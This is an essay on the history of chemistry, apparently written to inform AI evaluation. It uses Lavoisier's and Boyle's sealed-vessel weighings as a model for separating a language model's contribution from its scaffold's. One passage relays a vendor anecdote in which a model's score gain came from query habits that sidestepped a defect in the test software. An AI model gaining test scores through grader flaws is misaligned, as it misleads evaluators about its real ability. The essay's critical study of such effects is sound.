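# Lavoisier's sealed-vessel weighing as a model for evaluating AI systems together with their scaffolds and tools

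## The comparison and the terms it needs

Calcination is the heating of a metal in air until it turns to powder. Eighteenth-century chemists called this powder a calx (today's term is metal oxide). It weighs more than the original metal, and chemists had to explain where the added weight came from. People who test artificial intelligence have to explain a similar gain. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its score on the same tasks can rise by many percentage points when testers change the software that supports it, even though the model stays the same.

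In the 1770s, the French chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier (1743–1794) studied metals in part by sealing tin in glass and weighing the vessel with everything in it. This is a form of closed-system accounting, in which one draws a boundary, measures everything inside it before and after a change, and matches any gain in one part with a loss in another or with something that entered. Nobody writing on AI evaluation seems to have proposed Lavoisier's weighing as a model for it, so the parallel has no standard version. It may well fail in places, because no law conserves test scores the way weight is conserved in a chemical reaction.

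### The weight that metals gain

It was known long before Lavoisier that lead and tin gain weight when heated. An apothecary in Bergerac named Brun heated two pounds six ounces of tin in an open iron vessel for six hours, stirring continually, and recovered two pounds thirteen ounces of white calx. He asked the physician Jean Rey where the extra seven ounces had come from. Rey (1630), in *On an Enquiry into the Cause wherefore Tin and Lead Increase in Weight*, answered that they came from the air, arguing largely by ruling out other sources. Soot would have blackened the calx, and iron worn from the vessel would have darkened it. A vessel that lost so much iron would also not have survived years of daily use. Fumes from the charcoal could not pass through iron, and Rey found a similar gain when he calcined tin on a huge ingot fresh from the furnace, with no charcoal under it.

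Rey supposed that heat made the air dense and sticky, so that it clung to the grains of calx as water clings to sand. The historian Guerlac (1961), in *Lavoisier: The Crucial Year*, points out that this explanation is physical, not chemical, because the air adheres to a calx that the fire has already produced. Rey correctly identified air as the source of the added weight but was wrong about how it was added. He also could not weigh that air, because his vessel was open.

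Most chemists of the following century explained calcination by phlogiston, a fire principle that they thought left a body when it burned or was calcined. *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026) describes the later reversal, in which Lavoisier's side took a calx to be metal plus oxygen, whereas phlogiston chemists had taken a metal to be calx plus phlogiston. The older theory was hard to reconcile with the weight that metals gain when calcined, since a body that loses a substance should get lighter.

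Guerlac found that around 1770 chemists still disputed whether metals gain weight when calcined, so the phlogiston chemists were not simply ignoring an established fact. The Göttingen physician Rudolph Augustin Vogel had concluded from his own experiments that only lead gains weight. Hermann Boerhaave, a much greater authority, had found that an iron bar weighs the same hot and cold, and he suspected that the extra weight in a calx came from impurities, either acid from the fire or particles of the vessel or ladle.

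Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a lawyer and amateur chemist in Dijon, removed most of the doubt that metals gain weight when calcined with a book he published in 1772. He calcined copper, iron, steel, tin, antimony, bismuth and zinc in open vessels for between one and five hours, and weighed each before and after. Every one gained weight, and each metal had its own characteristic increase. He also explained why earlier experimenters had disagreed. One chemist had reported that antimony lost weight, but his crude sample was a quarter sulphur. Others had used a burning glass, which makes the metal spatter and fume. This work had to come first, because there was little use in arguing over the source of a gain that many laboratories could not reproduce.

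Guyton de Morveau's explanation of the gain was much worse than his measurements. He tried to save phlogiston with an argument from buoyancy. His *Dissertation sur le phlogistique* describes a balance with two 573-grain lead cubes in each pan and a 6-grain strip of cork between the cubes on one side. In air the pan with the cork sinks. Under water it rises, and it takes 28 grains to restore the balance, so adding matter has lowered the apparent weight. Guyton reasoned that if phlogiston is to air as cork is to water, a metal will weigh about one part in twenty less than it would without its phlogiston, and will regain that weight when the phlogiston leaves.

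Air is about eight hundred times less dense than water, so to buoy up a 573-grain piece of lead by 28 grains in air, the phlogiston would have to fill more than four hundred times the volume of the lead. According to Guerlac, Guyton's contemporaries soon found fault with his reasoning but accepted his experiments. Lavoisier took the gain in weight as a sign that something had joined the metal, and later identified it as "the most salubrious and purest portion of the air".

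### Models, scaffolds and tests

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so on its own it cannot open a file, run a program or look anything up. A tool is software that does one of these things when the model's output contains a request for it in an agreed format. The scaffold is the software around the model that writes its prompts (the text it receives), runs its tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), who compared scaffolds across a public leaderboard, also count prewritten guides to particular kinds of work, calls to other models, and procedures that sample several answers and take a vote as parts of the scaffold. Many writers call the scaffold a "harness" or "wrapper."

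A model together with its scaffold is called an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and a harness, or scaffold, and divides the harness into six parts: what the model can observe, how its context is put together, the control loop, the actions available to it, the store of saved work, and the checks on its output. In this account, the model supplies language understanding, reasoning and proposals for action, while the scaffold supplies everything needed to carry out those proposals.

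Two terms mark the ends of the range. The bare model is the trained model with as little scaffold as a test allows. The whole system is the model with its scaffold, tools, computing budget and any other help it receives during the test.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and its result is usually a score on a set of tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators run several trials and choose how to count them. For example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials at a task will pass about 98% of the time if at least one success in three trials is enough, but about 42% of the time if all three must succeed. Scores also depend on elicitation,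 which means using prompting, tools, scaffolds or further training to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators differ in how much effort they put into this, so a low score may be the result of little elicitation.

### One task through a scaffold

In an example task from Anthropic, an agent must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Suppose someone gives this task to Codex, OpenAI's software agent, whose workings Bolin (2026) describes in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

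The model receives much more than the sentence or two the user types. Before the user's request, it gets instructions written for that particular model, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. Each item has a role, such as "developer" or "user", that sets how much weight it should have if items conflict.

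The model's output from this prompt is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. The first output might be a request to print the login code. Codex runs the command, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next output is an edit to the code, and the one after that is a request to run the tests. One test fails because the edited code rejects an empty password but still accepts a missing one. Codex appends the error report. The model generates a second edit, the tests pass, and the next output is a message reporting that the work is done. Codex's rules end the loop there because the message contains no tool request.

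Longer jobs need a further step because a model can process only a limited number of tokens (the fragments into which software cuts text) at a time, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and the model continues from that.

The model produced the edits and the requests. The people who built and configured Codex chose the wording of the instructions, the tools, the permissions, the format of returned errors and when to shorten the history. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for agents in general and classes every step around the model's output as a scaffold decision, including how the software reads that output, when it retries and when it gives up. These decisions can determine the result. For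 example, if the scaffold in the login example had stopped after the first edit, a grader that checks for missing passwords would have failed the attempt, and the failure would have been recorded under the model's name.

### Two questions about a gain

An evaluator can answer either of two questions without answering the other: whether anything entered from outside the boundary, and how the total inside it should be divided among the parts.

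The first depends on the system boundary, which determines what counts as part of the thing measured. If only the bare model is inside the boundary, every tool and every line of the scaffold's instructions is outside help. A boundary around the whole system includes those, but other help may still come in, such as a web page that happens to contain the answer, more computing time than the last system had, or a hint from an engineer who has seen the tasks. Some of these sources can be turned off. For example, the web search tool in Bolin's sample configuration has a setting for external web access, which is off in the sample.

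Closing an opening to see whether the gain disappears is an old technique. Guyton stumbled on a version of it when he heated half an ounce of copper in a covered porcelain pot, over a fire so hot that the pot deformed and the lid stuck. When he broke the pot open, he found hardly any calx. He took this as confirmation that metals do not readily calcine in closed vessels, but did not try to explain why. Such a test can show that an opening matters, but finding out how much came through requires weighing what enters.

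The second question is attribution, or how much of a gain is due to each part of the system. The chemical analogy helps less here because scores, unlike weights, need not add up. Twelve grams of calx may consist of ten grams of metal and two of air, and these weights add up whichever the chemist weighs first. But suppose an old model in an old scaffold solves 40 tasks out of 100, a new scaffold alone raises this to 50, a new model alone raises it to 55, and the two together solve 80. The separate gains total 25 tasks, while the joint gain is 40. The other 15 are the interaction, the part of a joint gain that appears only when both components change. Crediting them to the model or the scaffold requires a convention beyond the scores themselves.

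Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, recounts a case of this kind from Anthropic. A newer model seemed to have improved greatly. An engineer read the transcripts and found that the model tended to add row limits to its database queries, which happened to help it avoid a defect in the test software. Once the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. This is a vendor's anecdote without figures, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. But the apparent improvement depended on both the model's tendency and the defect, so it was a mistake to call it a property of the model.

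Not everyone needs to divide the total between the model and the scaffold. A company choosing a coding agent will run the two together, so the total is enough. It is often enough, too, for a safety assessor who asks whether a released system could help with a cyberattack. Both still need an answer to the first question, because a score inflated by leaked answers will not carry over into use. They may also want different totals. Gundlach and colleagues advise running the scaffold that people will actually use if the aim is to predict typical performance, and running several and taking the best result if the aim is to find the maximum.

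Forecasters, however, need to know how much of a gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. If scaffolds produced most of last year's gains, then next year's depend on how much room for improvement scaffolds have left, and a combined score doesn't show that. Anyone ranking models needs the same breakdown. *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) had already criticized agent benchmarks for confusing the needs of model developers with those of people who build products on the models. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that people read the same published score as a fact about a model, a measure of the field's progress and a fact about a deployed agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. That is a little too strong, and they qualify it themselves by noting that if every model runs in the same disclosed scaffold, the resulting ranking is valid for that scaffold. A single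 column of scores can't show whether the ranking would hold in a different one.

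## Water boiled for 101 days: solid matter that came from the vessel

Four years before he turned to metals, Lavoisier studied why a little solid matter always stays behind when water boils away in a glass vessel. According to the reference site daviddarling.info, this residue seemed to confirm an old belief that water can turn partly into earth, the chemists' name for dry mineral matter. Lavoisier suspected that the solid came from the glass.

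### The evidence that water turns into earth

The best-known evidence came from an experiment with a willow tree, which the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont described in the seventeenth century. *Topic 3 Chemistry During the European Renaissance*, a set of course notes, reproduces his account. Van Helmont dried 200 pounds of earth in an oven, put it in a pot and planted a willow shoot weighing five pounds. For five years he gave it only rain or distilled water. The tree then weighed 169 pounds and about three ounces, not counting the leaves it had shed in four autumns, so it had gained about 164 pounds of wood, bark and root. When he dried the earth again, it had lost only about two ounces.

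Van Helmont had accounted for the tree's weight as if the system were closed, but it was open to the air. The tin-plated iron lid he put over the pot to keep out dust had holes in it, and the tree itself stood outside the lid. Plants build most of their dry matter from carbon dioxide, which he did not weigh and had no reason to suspect. His weighing of the earth was good evidence that the earth had not supplied the tree's matter. His mistake was to credit the whole gain to water, the only other input he knew of.

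Guerlac (1973), in *Lavoisier Antoine-Laurent*, reports that Robert Boyle, the Anglo-Irish natural philosopher, drew the same conclusion from similar experiments, and that the authority of the two men kept the belief alive. In the eighteenth century the German physician Johann Theodor Eller repeated the plant experiments with hyacinth bulbs. He also shook water violently for a long time in a closed vessel, and earth appeared. This was harder to dismiss than the willow experiment because solid matter has few ways into a closed vessel, but Eller's result could not rule out that the earth came from the vessel itself.

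By the 1760s the question mattered to the water supply of Paris. The engineer Antoine de Parcieux wanted to bring in water from the river Yvette by an open canal, and the Academy of Sciences and the Faculty of Medicine had each sponsored tests of its purity. The testers evaporated a sample to dryness and weighed the residue. If boiling turned some of the water into earth, the test itself had produced part of the residue, and the testers could not tell how much solid matter the river water had contained.

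The physicist Jean-Baptiste Le Roy discussed the problem at a public meeting of the Academy in 1767. He did not believe that water changed into earth. He suggested that earth is essential to water, or at least closely associated with it, and that the two pass over together in distillation. If he was right, distilling could never produce water free of earth.

### The pelican and the order of weighings

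Lavoisier came to the problem in the late summer of 1768, when he needed very pure water as a standard for his hydrometer, a float that measures the density of a liquid. He distilled rainwater repeatedly. Each distillation left a small residue, yet the water's density did not change appreciably. Believers in transmutation would have expected the residue to keep appearing, and so would Le Roy. It occurred to Lavoisier that the boiling water might be dissolving some of the glass.

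Lavoisier was already in the habit of tracking weights. Beretta's *Lavoisier, Antoine-Laurent*, a later supplement to Guerlac's article, notes that in early 1765 Lavoisier drew up balance sheets of weights before and after distillation for his work on gypsum. He showed that the vapour gypsum gives off when strongly heated is pure water and makes up about a quarter of the mineral's weight. He also found that the plaster left behind combines with water again when it sets.

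For the new experiment he used a pelican, a glass vessel with a domed cap and two hollow handles that run from the cap back down to the body. Vapour rises, condenses in the cap and trickles down through the handles, so the same water distils over and over without anyone opening the vessel. In ordinary repeated distillation the chemist has to pour the water back each time, with a chance of losing some or letting in dust. Guerlac gives the steps in this order:

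1. Lavoisier cleaned the empty pelican and weighed it.
2. He put in water that he had already distilled several times and weighed the two together. Subtracting the first weight gave him the weight of the water.
3. He heated the pelican on a bath of sand from 24 October 1768 to 1 February 1769, which was 101 days. Solid particles became visible after a few weeks. At the end he weighed the pelican with everything still in it.
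4. He moved the water and the particles to another glass container, dried the pelican and weighed it alone.
5. He weighed the particles, evaporated the water to dryness and weighed the residue.

The pelican and its contents together weighed the same as before, as far as Lavoisier could detect. The dried pelican was significantly lighter. The solid particles and residue together weighed about as much as the glass had lost.

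According to the figures usually quoted from Lavoisier's memoir, the pelican lost 17.4 grains. The loose particles weighed 4.9 grains and the residue 15.5, for a total of 20.4. A French grain was about 53 milligrams, so the glass lost a little over 0.9 grams and the solid weighed a little under 1.1 grams.

The solid therefore weighed three grains more than the pelican had lost, or about 17% more. Lavoisier attributed the excess to the other glass vessels he had used after emptying the pelican, since the water would have dissolved some of their glass too. This is plausible, because extra dissolved glass would add to the solid. But the pelican's weights alone are not enough to confirm it. They leave about a seventh of the solid without a known source, and some of that could in principle have come from the water. They do rule out the claim that water had produced all of the solid, or even most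 of it.

### What each weighing excluded

The four available explanations of the solid predict different weights. The table assumes that no water escapes and that the chemist removes all the solid before weighing the water.

| Source of the solid | Closed pelican and contents | Pelican emptied and dried | Water without the solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter entered from outside | Heavier | Unchanged | Unchanged |
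| Water turned into earth | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lighter |
| The water had contained the earth all along | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lighter |
| Water dissolved the glass | Unchanged | Lighter | Unchanged |

The constant total rules out only one of these, the entry of matter from outside. Someone who believed that water turns into earth would have predicted the same total as Lavoisier, because the new earth would weigh as much as the water it replaced. If Lavoisier had stopped after weighing the closed pelican, he would have had no evidence against transmutation, because the total does not show how the weight was divided among the vessel, the water and the solid matter.

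The constant total weight rules out outside sources only under two conditions. First, the balance must be able to detect a change as small as the amount in dispute, which here was about a gram in a large glass vessel full of water. A balance that missed a change of an ounce would have shown a constant total whether or not a gram had entered. Second, nothing must escape while something else enters. A vessel that leaked a gram of vapour and took in a gram of dust would have kept its weight. The constant total alone does not make such a coincidence unlikely, but the close match between the weight of the solid and the weight lost by the glass does.

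Lavoisier identified the source of the solid matter by weighing the dried pelican, which had lost as much weight as the solid matter weighed. The encyclopedia article *Antoine Laurent Lavoisier* puts this finding in the same sentence as the constant total weight and treats the two as a single proof that water does not become earth. They are better kept apart, because the case against transmutation depends almost entirely on the vessel's loss of weight.

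Lavoisier could in principle have weighed the water instead, since there would have been about a gram less of it if water had turned into earth. But water clings to glass and evaporates during pouring, so a missing gram would have been hard to interpret. A dry vessel is much easier to weigh reliably.

The weighings could not distinguish transmutation from Le Roy's theory, since both predict an unchanged vessel and lighter water. This hardly mattered, because most of the solid came from the glass, leaving little for either theory to explain. Guerlac identifies the solid as silica, the main ingredient of glass.

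Lavoisier presented the result to the Academy in November 1770, almost two years after he had finished, and the full account came out only in 1773. According to Guerlac, the experiment showed that water did not turn into earth and was "probably an unchangeable element". The second claim goes well beyond the weights, because showing that boiling does not turn water into earth does not show that water can't change in other ways. In a 1783 memoir that Beretta discusses, Lavoisier himself argued that water is not a simple substance. It is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen.

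The two observations had supported the same belief, but tracing the solid in the pelican to the glass did not reveal the source of the willow's dry matter, most of which came from the air.

### The vessel and the scaffold

Of Lavoisier's experiments, this one is the closest to the problem of telling a model's contribution from its scaffold's. The glass in his later work on tin only had to keep outside air out, whereas the glass of the pelican supplied the solid matter that chemists had credited to the water. They were studying water and thought of the vessel as equipment, so they looked to the water for the source of the solid. Evaluators studying a model can easily treat its scaffold the same way.

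Take the login task again, in which an agent has to stop people from getting in without a password. Suppose the scaffold contains a prewritten guide to login code, with an instruction to reject missing passwords as well as empty ones. The agent handles both cases and passes. It still passes after the evaluators cut off web access, hold the computing budget fixed and check that no answers have leaked. Like the constant weight of the closed pelican, this is evidence that the success did not depend on outside help, but not that the model would have handled missing passwords without the guide. If the evaluators report the pass as the model's own ability, they may be repeating the mistake of the chemists who thought that water had produced the earth.

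The parallel weakens at the next step, where Lavoisier dried the pelican and weighed it. He could weigh the glass and the water separately, before and after, in the same units. A scaffold with no model makes no edits and solves no login tasks, and a bare model cannot open the file. Both might score zero, so their separate scores would not show what each contributes when they run together.

An evaluator also cannot tell how much a scaffold contributed by inspecting it after the test. Glass that loses a gram of silica becomes a gram lighter, but a written guide is unchanged after it supplies the decisive idea, and it can still help with many other tasks.

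If Lavoisier had been unable to weigh the glass pelican, he could have boiled the same water in a silver vessel for 101 days and looked for the solid. If none had appeared, the glass would have been the likely source. Evaluators do something similar when they run one model in several scaffolds, or remove most of the scaffold to see what the model can still do.

Such a comparison answers a different question from the one Lavoisier's balance answered. All the silica that left the pelican came from the glass, but the glass was not the only cause of its release. A dry pelican would not shed a gram of silica in 101 days. The solid appeared because hot water acted on glass for a long time, and with cold water or a silver vessel there would have been far less of it, or none. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the effect was due to the heat and what percentage to the glass.

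Lavoisier did not need to settle the question about causes, because he wanted to know where the solid had come from, and matter can be traced from one place to another. Evaluators can't trace a test score this way and can observe only how it changes when they change the model, the scaffold or both, so they still face the question about causes.

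## Tin heated in sealed glass: two explanations of the added weight

In the 1670s Robert Boyle sealed tin and lead in glass, heated them, and found that they gained weight. He concluded that particles of fire had passed through the glass. In 1774 Lavoisier got the same result with tin, but he concluded that the added weight came from the air inside the vessel. Much of their disagreement stems from the fact that Lavoisier weighed the vessel after heating it but before opening it, and Boyle did not.

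### Boyle's trials

In 1673 Boyle set out to show that fire and flame have weight, in *Essays of the Strange Subtlety Great Efficacy Determinate Nature of Effluviums*. He began with open vessels. An ounce of tin (480 grains of about 65 milligrams each) gained 60 grains after about two hours in an assayer's furnace on a shallow cup of bone ash. A critic could say that smoke or salts from the fuel had settled on the metal, so Boyle moved to glass vessels, which he first stopped with paper and later melted shut.

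Boyle's first sealed retort, a glass flask with a long neck, burst with a noise like a gun after about three-quarters of an hour over bare coals. After that, he had the glass warmed before sealing to let some of the air escape, so the vessel was less likely to burst. His assistant then melted the neck shut and kept the metal molten, usually for an hour or more. When the glass was cold, Boyle broke the neck, took out the metal and its calx, and weighed them on the balance he had used at the start.

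| Material sealed in glass | Source of heat | Gain in grains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ounces of tin | Charcoal | Just over 23 |
| 2 ounces of tin | Charcoal | 12 |
| 4 ounces of lead | Charcoal | Just over 13 |
| 2 ounces of tin | Burning sulphur | 11½ |
| 1 ounce of lead | Burning alcohol | Nearly 6 |
| ¼ ounce of red coral | Charcoal | About 3½ |

The trials with sulphur and alcohol answered the objection that a charcoal fire is coarse and full of other matter. Boyle chose alcohol because it burns away completely and leaves no soot.

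When he broke the neck of the retort that held two ounces of tin, he heard air rush in. He explained that the air inside was thin because the glass had been hot when it was sealed. He heard the same noise after heating lead over an alcohol flame, and took it as a sign that the vessel had been tight. He was right on both points, but air would also have rushed into an empty retort sealed hot, so he could not tell from the noise whether the metal had used up any of the air.

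### The case for flame passing through glass

Boyle reasoned that, since the metal had gained weight and nothing could have entered by the neck, the added matter had either passed through the glass or come from the glass itself. To test the second possibility, he weighed two empty glasses, kept them on hot coals for a long time, and weighed them again. The readings were unsteady, and one vessel seemed at one point to have gained more than half a grain. He could conclude little more than that the glass was very unlikely to have supplied a gain of 12 or 23 grains.

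The fire was the remaining possible source of the added weight. Boyle thought that flame acts on a metal as a solvent does, breaking it up and leaving some flame particles attached. He suggested that heat might open the pores of the glass, letting the fastest and smallest of these particles through.

Boyle also had to explain why metals gained much less weight in sealed glass than in an open fire. A single ounce of tin in the furnace had gained more than twice as much as eight ounces in a sealed flask. He proposed that the glass strained out the larger particles of flame. A limited supply of air explains the difference just as well. If the added weight comes from air, the gain should stop when the air in the sealed retort runs out, whereas flame should keep coming through the glass for as long as the fire burns.

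Boyle mentions experiments of his own that gave evidence against the idea that air can pass through glass. But he never accounted for the air already in the retort when he sealed it.

Evaluators can leave the same gap when they seal off a test. Suppose the agent in the login example passes with no network connection, and the evaluators suspect that it had help. They may look for a way it could have reached the network when the working folder had contained a saved copy of the repaired code from the start. Cutting the connection only keeps new material out, so someone also has to list what the test environment already contains.

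*Tömegmegmaradás elve; mérés és számolás a kémiában* (Szabadváry, 1978), a conference paper on measurement in chemistry, suggests that Boyle's seal leaked. In some trials, however, Boyle heard air rush in when he opened the vessel, which counts against a leak in those trials. The tin could also have gained weight without a leak, since Lavoisier's tin did so in a vessel that did not leak.

Boyle was probably right that the sealed metals gained weight, but his figures are a poor guide to how much. Twelve grains is about 0.78 grams, the mass of all the oxygen in nearly three litres of air at room temperature. The retort would have had to be larger still, because it was hot when sealed and so held less air, yet Boyle calls it "a little Retort". His coral also gained 3½ grains inside a thin glass bubble, which is suspicious because coral is mostly calcium carbonate and has no obvious reason to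 gain weight in a closed vessel. Some air may have entered while the necks were still open, or chips of glass may have reached the balance.

### Lavoisier's sealed note

Lavoisier had already suspected for two years that the added weight came from air when he first sealed tin in glass. Guerlac's *Lavoisier Antoine-Laurent* traces the suspicion to Guyton's book of 1772. That autumn Lavoisier burned weighed amounts of phosphorus and sulphur. Burning them absorbed air, and the acids that formed weighed more than the substances burned.

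Lavoisier then tested the idea on a metal by reversing calcination. If a calx is a metal combined with air, turning it back into metal should release the air. He heated a lead calx with charcoal in a closed apparatus, which released a large volume of gas. In November 1772 he left a dated, sealed paper with the secretary of the Academy of Sciences, which was a way for chemists to establish priority. The Academy opened it on 5 May 1773.

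The English text of the note appears in the chemist William Ramsay's history *The Gases of the Atmosphere* (1896). In the note, Lavoisier puts the gas at no less than a thousand times the volume of the calx and treats it as air that the lead had taken up. The measurement was flawed because the charcoal disappears in the process and some of its matter ends up in the gas. Ramsay presumes that Lavoisier collected a mixture of oxides of carbon. The note therefore gave good reason to think that a calx contains something that can become a gas, but it could not show that this was ordinary air.

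### The tin experiment as an account

The experiments on tin instead measured what the metal took up. The full title of Lavoisier's memoir, which Le Moyne College's *Lavoisier tin calcination* gives in English, mentions both the "calcination of tin in closed vessels" and the cause of the gain in weight. The memoir is in the Academy's volume for 1774, which came out in 1777.

In Ramsay's account, Lavoisier put the tin in a retort with its neck drawn out to a fine tube, and heated it on a sand bath until the metal melted. The heat drove out part of the air, which he collected and weighed. He sealed the tip, let the retort cool and weighed it. Then he heated it again until calcination stopped, let it cool, and weighed it still sealed, finding its weight unchanged. When he broke the tip, air hissed in, and he weighed the retort again. Last, he weighed the tin and its calx by themselves.

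Ramsay gives only one weight, a gain of about 10 grains with a large retort. The table below uses this as the gain over the weight of the cold, open retort at the start. It also uses an assumed figure of 40 grains for the air driven out by the first heating, chosen only to show the arithmetic. The table includes Lavoisier's explanation, Boyle's, and one that Boyle tested and rejected, in which the added matter comes from the glass.

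| Weighing, compared with the cold open retort or the original tin | From the air in the retort | From flame passing through the glass | From the glass itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retort sealed, before calcination | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Retort still sealed, after calcination | −40 | −30 | −40 |
| Retort opened, after air has entered | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Tin and calx alone | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If Lavoisier was right, heat drives 40 grains of air out of the retort before he seals it. While it is sealed, the tin takes 10 grains from the remaining air, and the total weight stays the same. When he breaks the neck, 50 grains of air enter: 40 replace the air that the heat drove out, and 10 replace the air that joined the tin. The retort and its contents therefore weigh 10 grains more than they did before heating, which is the weight the tin gained.

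Boyle made only the last of these weighings, and its result would be the same under all three explanations. Weighing the opened retort as well would have ruled out the glass as the source of the added weight, but it would not have shown whether the source was air or flame, since the retort would gain 10 grains either way.

The second weighing, made after calcination while the retort is still sealed, distinguishes the two explanations. If flame had come through the glass and stuck to the metal, the sealed retort would have been 10 grains heavier. If the metal had taken up air already inside, the total weight would not have changed. Weighing the retort after opening its neck can't distinguish the explanations, because the air that enters makes the total the same under both.

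The constant total mattered more here than in the pelican experiment, because one of the two explanations for the tin's added weight was that something had entered the vessel from outside, and a constant total is direct evidence against that.

Lavoisier weighed the closed retort, the air that left it before sealing, and the air that entered when he opened it. Without weighing the air around the retort, he could then work out how much of the enclosed air had disappeared.

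Ramsay reports that this amount always equalled the gain in the tin. By today's densities the two should differ slightly, because oxygen is about a tenth heavier than common air, and the air that enters the retort replaces the missing oxygen by volume. A gain of 10 grains in the tin should therefore go with a net inflow of about 9 grains. The match was still close enough to identify the enclosed air as the source of the added weight.

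A second result, which could be observed with little need for weighing, supported the same explanation. Calcination stopped after a time although the fire was still burning, and it went further in a large retort than in a small one, as one would expect if the tin was using up a limited stock of air. Boyle's view that fire particles passed through the glass could explain a slow gain in weight, but not why the gain stopped or why the size of the vessel mattered so much.

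The quantities fit too. A student exercise from Le Moyne College uses data from one of Lavoisier's runs, in which the sealed vessel held about 0.025 moles of air, or roughly 0.6 litres at room temperature. A fifth of that is oxygen, which weighs about 0.16 grams, or three French grains. The tin could not have gained much more than three grains, however long it was heated.

Boyle did not weigh the heated vessel before opening it. AI evaluators can make the equivalent check by running an agent offline and grading its work before anyone restores the connection. Lavoisier could also check the tin's gain against the air's loss, but a rise in a test score has no corresponding loss to check it against.

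According to Szabadváry, the Russian chemist Mikhail Lomonosov showed in 1756, 18 years before Lavoisier's experiments on tin, that a sealed flask keeps its weight when metal burns inside it. This was enough to refute Boyle's claim that weighable flame had entered the vessel. Szabadváry credits both men with this result and mentions only the constant weight. A constant weight alone doesn't show whether the metal's added weight came from the air or the glass, so Lavoisier's measurement of the air that entered also matters.

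### Which part of the air

Lavoisier had traced the added weight to the air in the retort, but he did not yet know what kind of matter had left it. Le Moyne College reports that he estimated that only about a fifth of the air took part. This fits the modern explanation, in which one ingredient of the air combines with the metal and the rest cannot. It would also fit if air were uniform and could no longer support calcination once the metal had absorbed some of it. To decide between the two explanations, he needed to extract the absorbed air from a calx and test it.

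Most calces turn back into metal only when heated with charcoal or something similar, and the gas that comes off is fixed air, now called carbon dioxide. Lavoisier points out in *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals* that this doesn't prove the calx contained fixed air, because the charcoal contributes to the gas. To avoid this problem, he tried iron calx, which a large burning glass could reduce without charcoal, but the gas mixed with the common air already in the collecting bell and his tests were inconclusive.

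The red calx of mercury was more suitable. In 1774 the French chemists Pierre Bayen and Cadet de Gassicourt reported that heat alone turns it back into mercury. That October the English chemist Joseph Priestley dined with Lavoisier in Paris and described a gas he had obtained from the same substance. A candle burned more brightly in this gas than in common air.

Historians differ over how much Lavoisier owed to this conversation. Ramsay thinks Lavoisier's ideas became precise only after it. Guerlac's *Lavoisier Antoine-Laurent* argues that Lavoisier already knew of the red calx and would have expected it to give off some kind of air if it was a true calx. Lavoisier's first tests in early 1775 support Guerlac to some extent, since Lavoisier was checking for fixed air and did not at first look for the properties Priestley had described.

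The memoir describes two runs, each with one French ounce of the calx. In the first, Lavoisier added 48 grains of powdered charcoal. Within 45 minutes he had 64 cubic inches of gas. Like fixed air, it put out candles, killed animals and clouded limewater. The red powder therefore behaved like any other calx.

For the second run he left out the charcoal and kept everything else the same. The reduction needed more heat and took two and a half hours. He collected 78 cubic inches of gas, which hardly clouded limewater. Animals could live in it, candles flared up, and charcoal burned almost as brightly as phosphorus.

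Lavoisier started this run with one French ounce (576 grains) of material and recovered 522 grains of mercury, so 54 grains were missing. He supposed that all of the missing weight had become gas, which gives about two-thirds of a grain per cubic inch, and he remarked that common air weighs nearly the same.

But mercury calx is only about 7.4% oxygen, so an ounce of it should release about 43 grains. The other 11 grains were probably mercury that he failed to collect. Because he found the weight of the gas by subtraction, he counted any lost mercury as gas, which made the new gas seem heavier than it was.

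Lavoisier read the memoir to the Academy in late April 1775. In that version the principle that combines with metals is "the air itself entire without alteration, without decomposition". He had noticed that the recovered gas was better than common air for breathing and burning, but he thought it was common air in a purer state.

One of Lavoisier's tests had encouraged him to think that his gas was the same as common air. Chemists judged the quality of an air by mixing it with nitrous air (now called nitric oxide), which combines with oxygen and makes the volume shrink. Lavoisier added nitrous air in the proportion of one third and reported that his gas shrank as common air does. A dose that small is soon used up, and any remaining oxygen then causes no further shrinkage, so a gas with far more oxygen than common air can shrink by about the same amount.

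The 1775 wording was also hard to reconcile with Lavoisier's work on tin. If metals combine with air as a whole, it is unclear why calcination should stop with about four-fifths of the air left over. Le Moyne College says that Lavoisier already thought of the active fifth as a distinct component. Since the tin memoir didn't appear until 1777, he may have formed that idea after the experiments.

Lavoisier read a revised version of the mercury memoir in August 1778, and the Academy published it that year. He kept the same experiments but now identified the principle as the purest portion of the air, and he dropped the test with nitrous air. He also changed his account of fixed air. In 1775 he had called it natural to conclude that fixed air is common air combined with phlogiston, as Priestley believed, but he had doubts and asked readers to suspend judgement. In 1778 he stated that it is a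 combination of charcoal with the respirable part of the air.

The two runs of 1775 did not show what the rest of the air was like, because both began with a finished calx. Lavoisier's textbook, the *Traité élémentaire de chimie*, describes an experiment in which he made the calx and then broke it down, and Ramsay gives the figures. Lavoisier heated four ounces of mercury for twelve days in a retort that opened into a jar of air standing over mercury. The air shrank by about a sixth, and the mercury formed 45 grains of red calx. Heated on its own, this calx gave back 41½ grains of mercury and seven or eight cubic inches of gas.

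This time the missing weight was 3½ grains, or between 0.44 and 0.5 grains per cubic inch. The modern figure for oxygen is about 0.5, so this accounting of the weight was much better than the one from 1775. A candle burned brightly in the recovered gas. In the air left in the jar, about five-sixths of the original volume, candles went out and animals could not live.

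## Fermentation and the phlogiston dispute: what balanced weights could not settle

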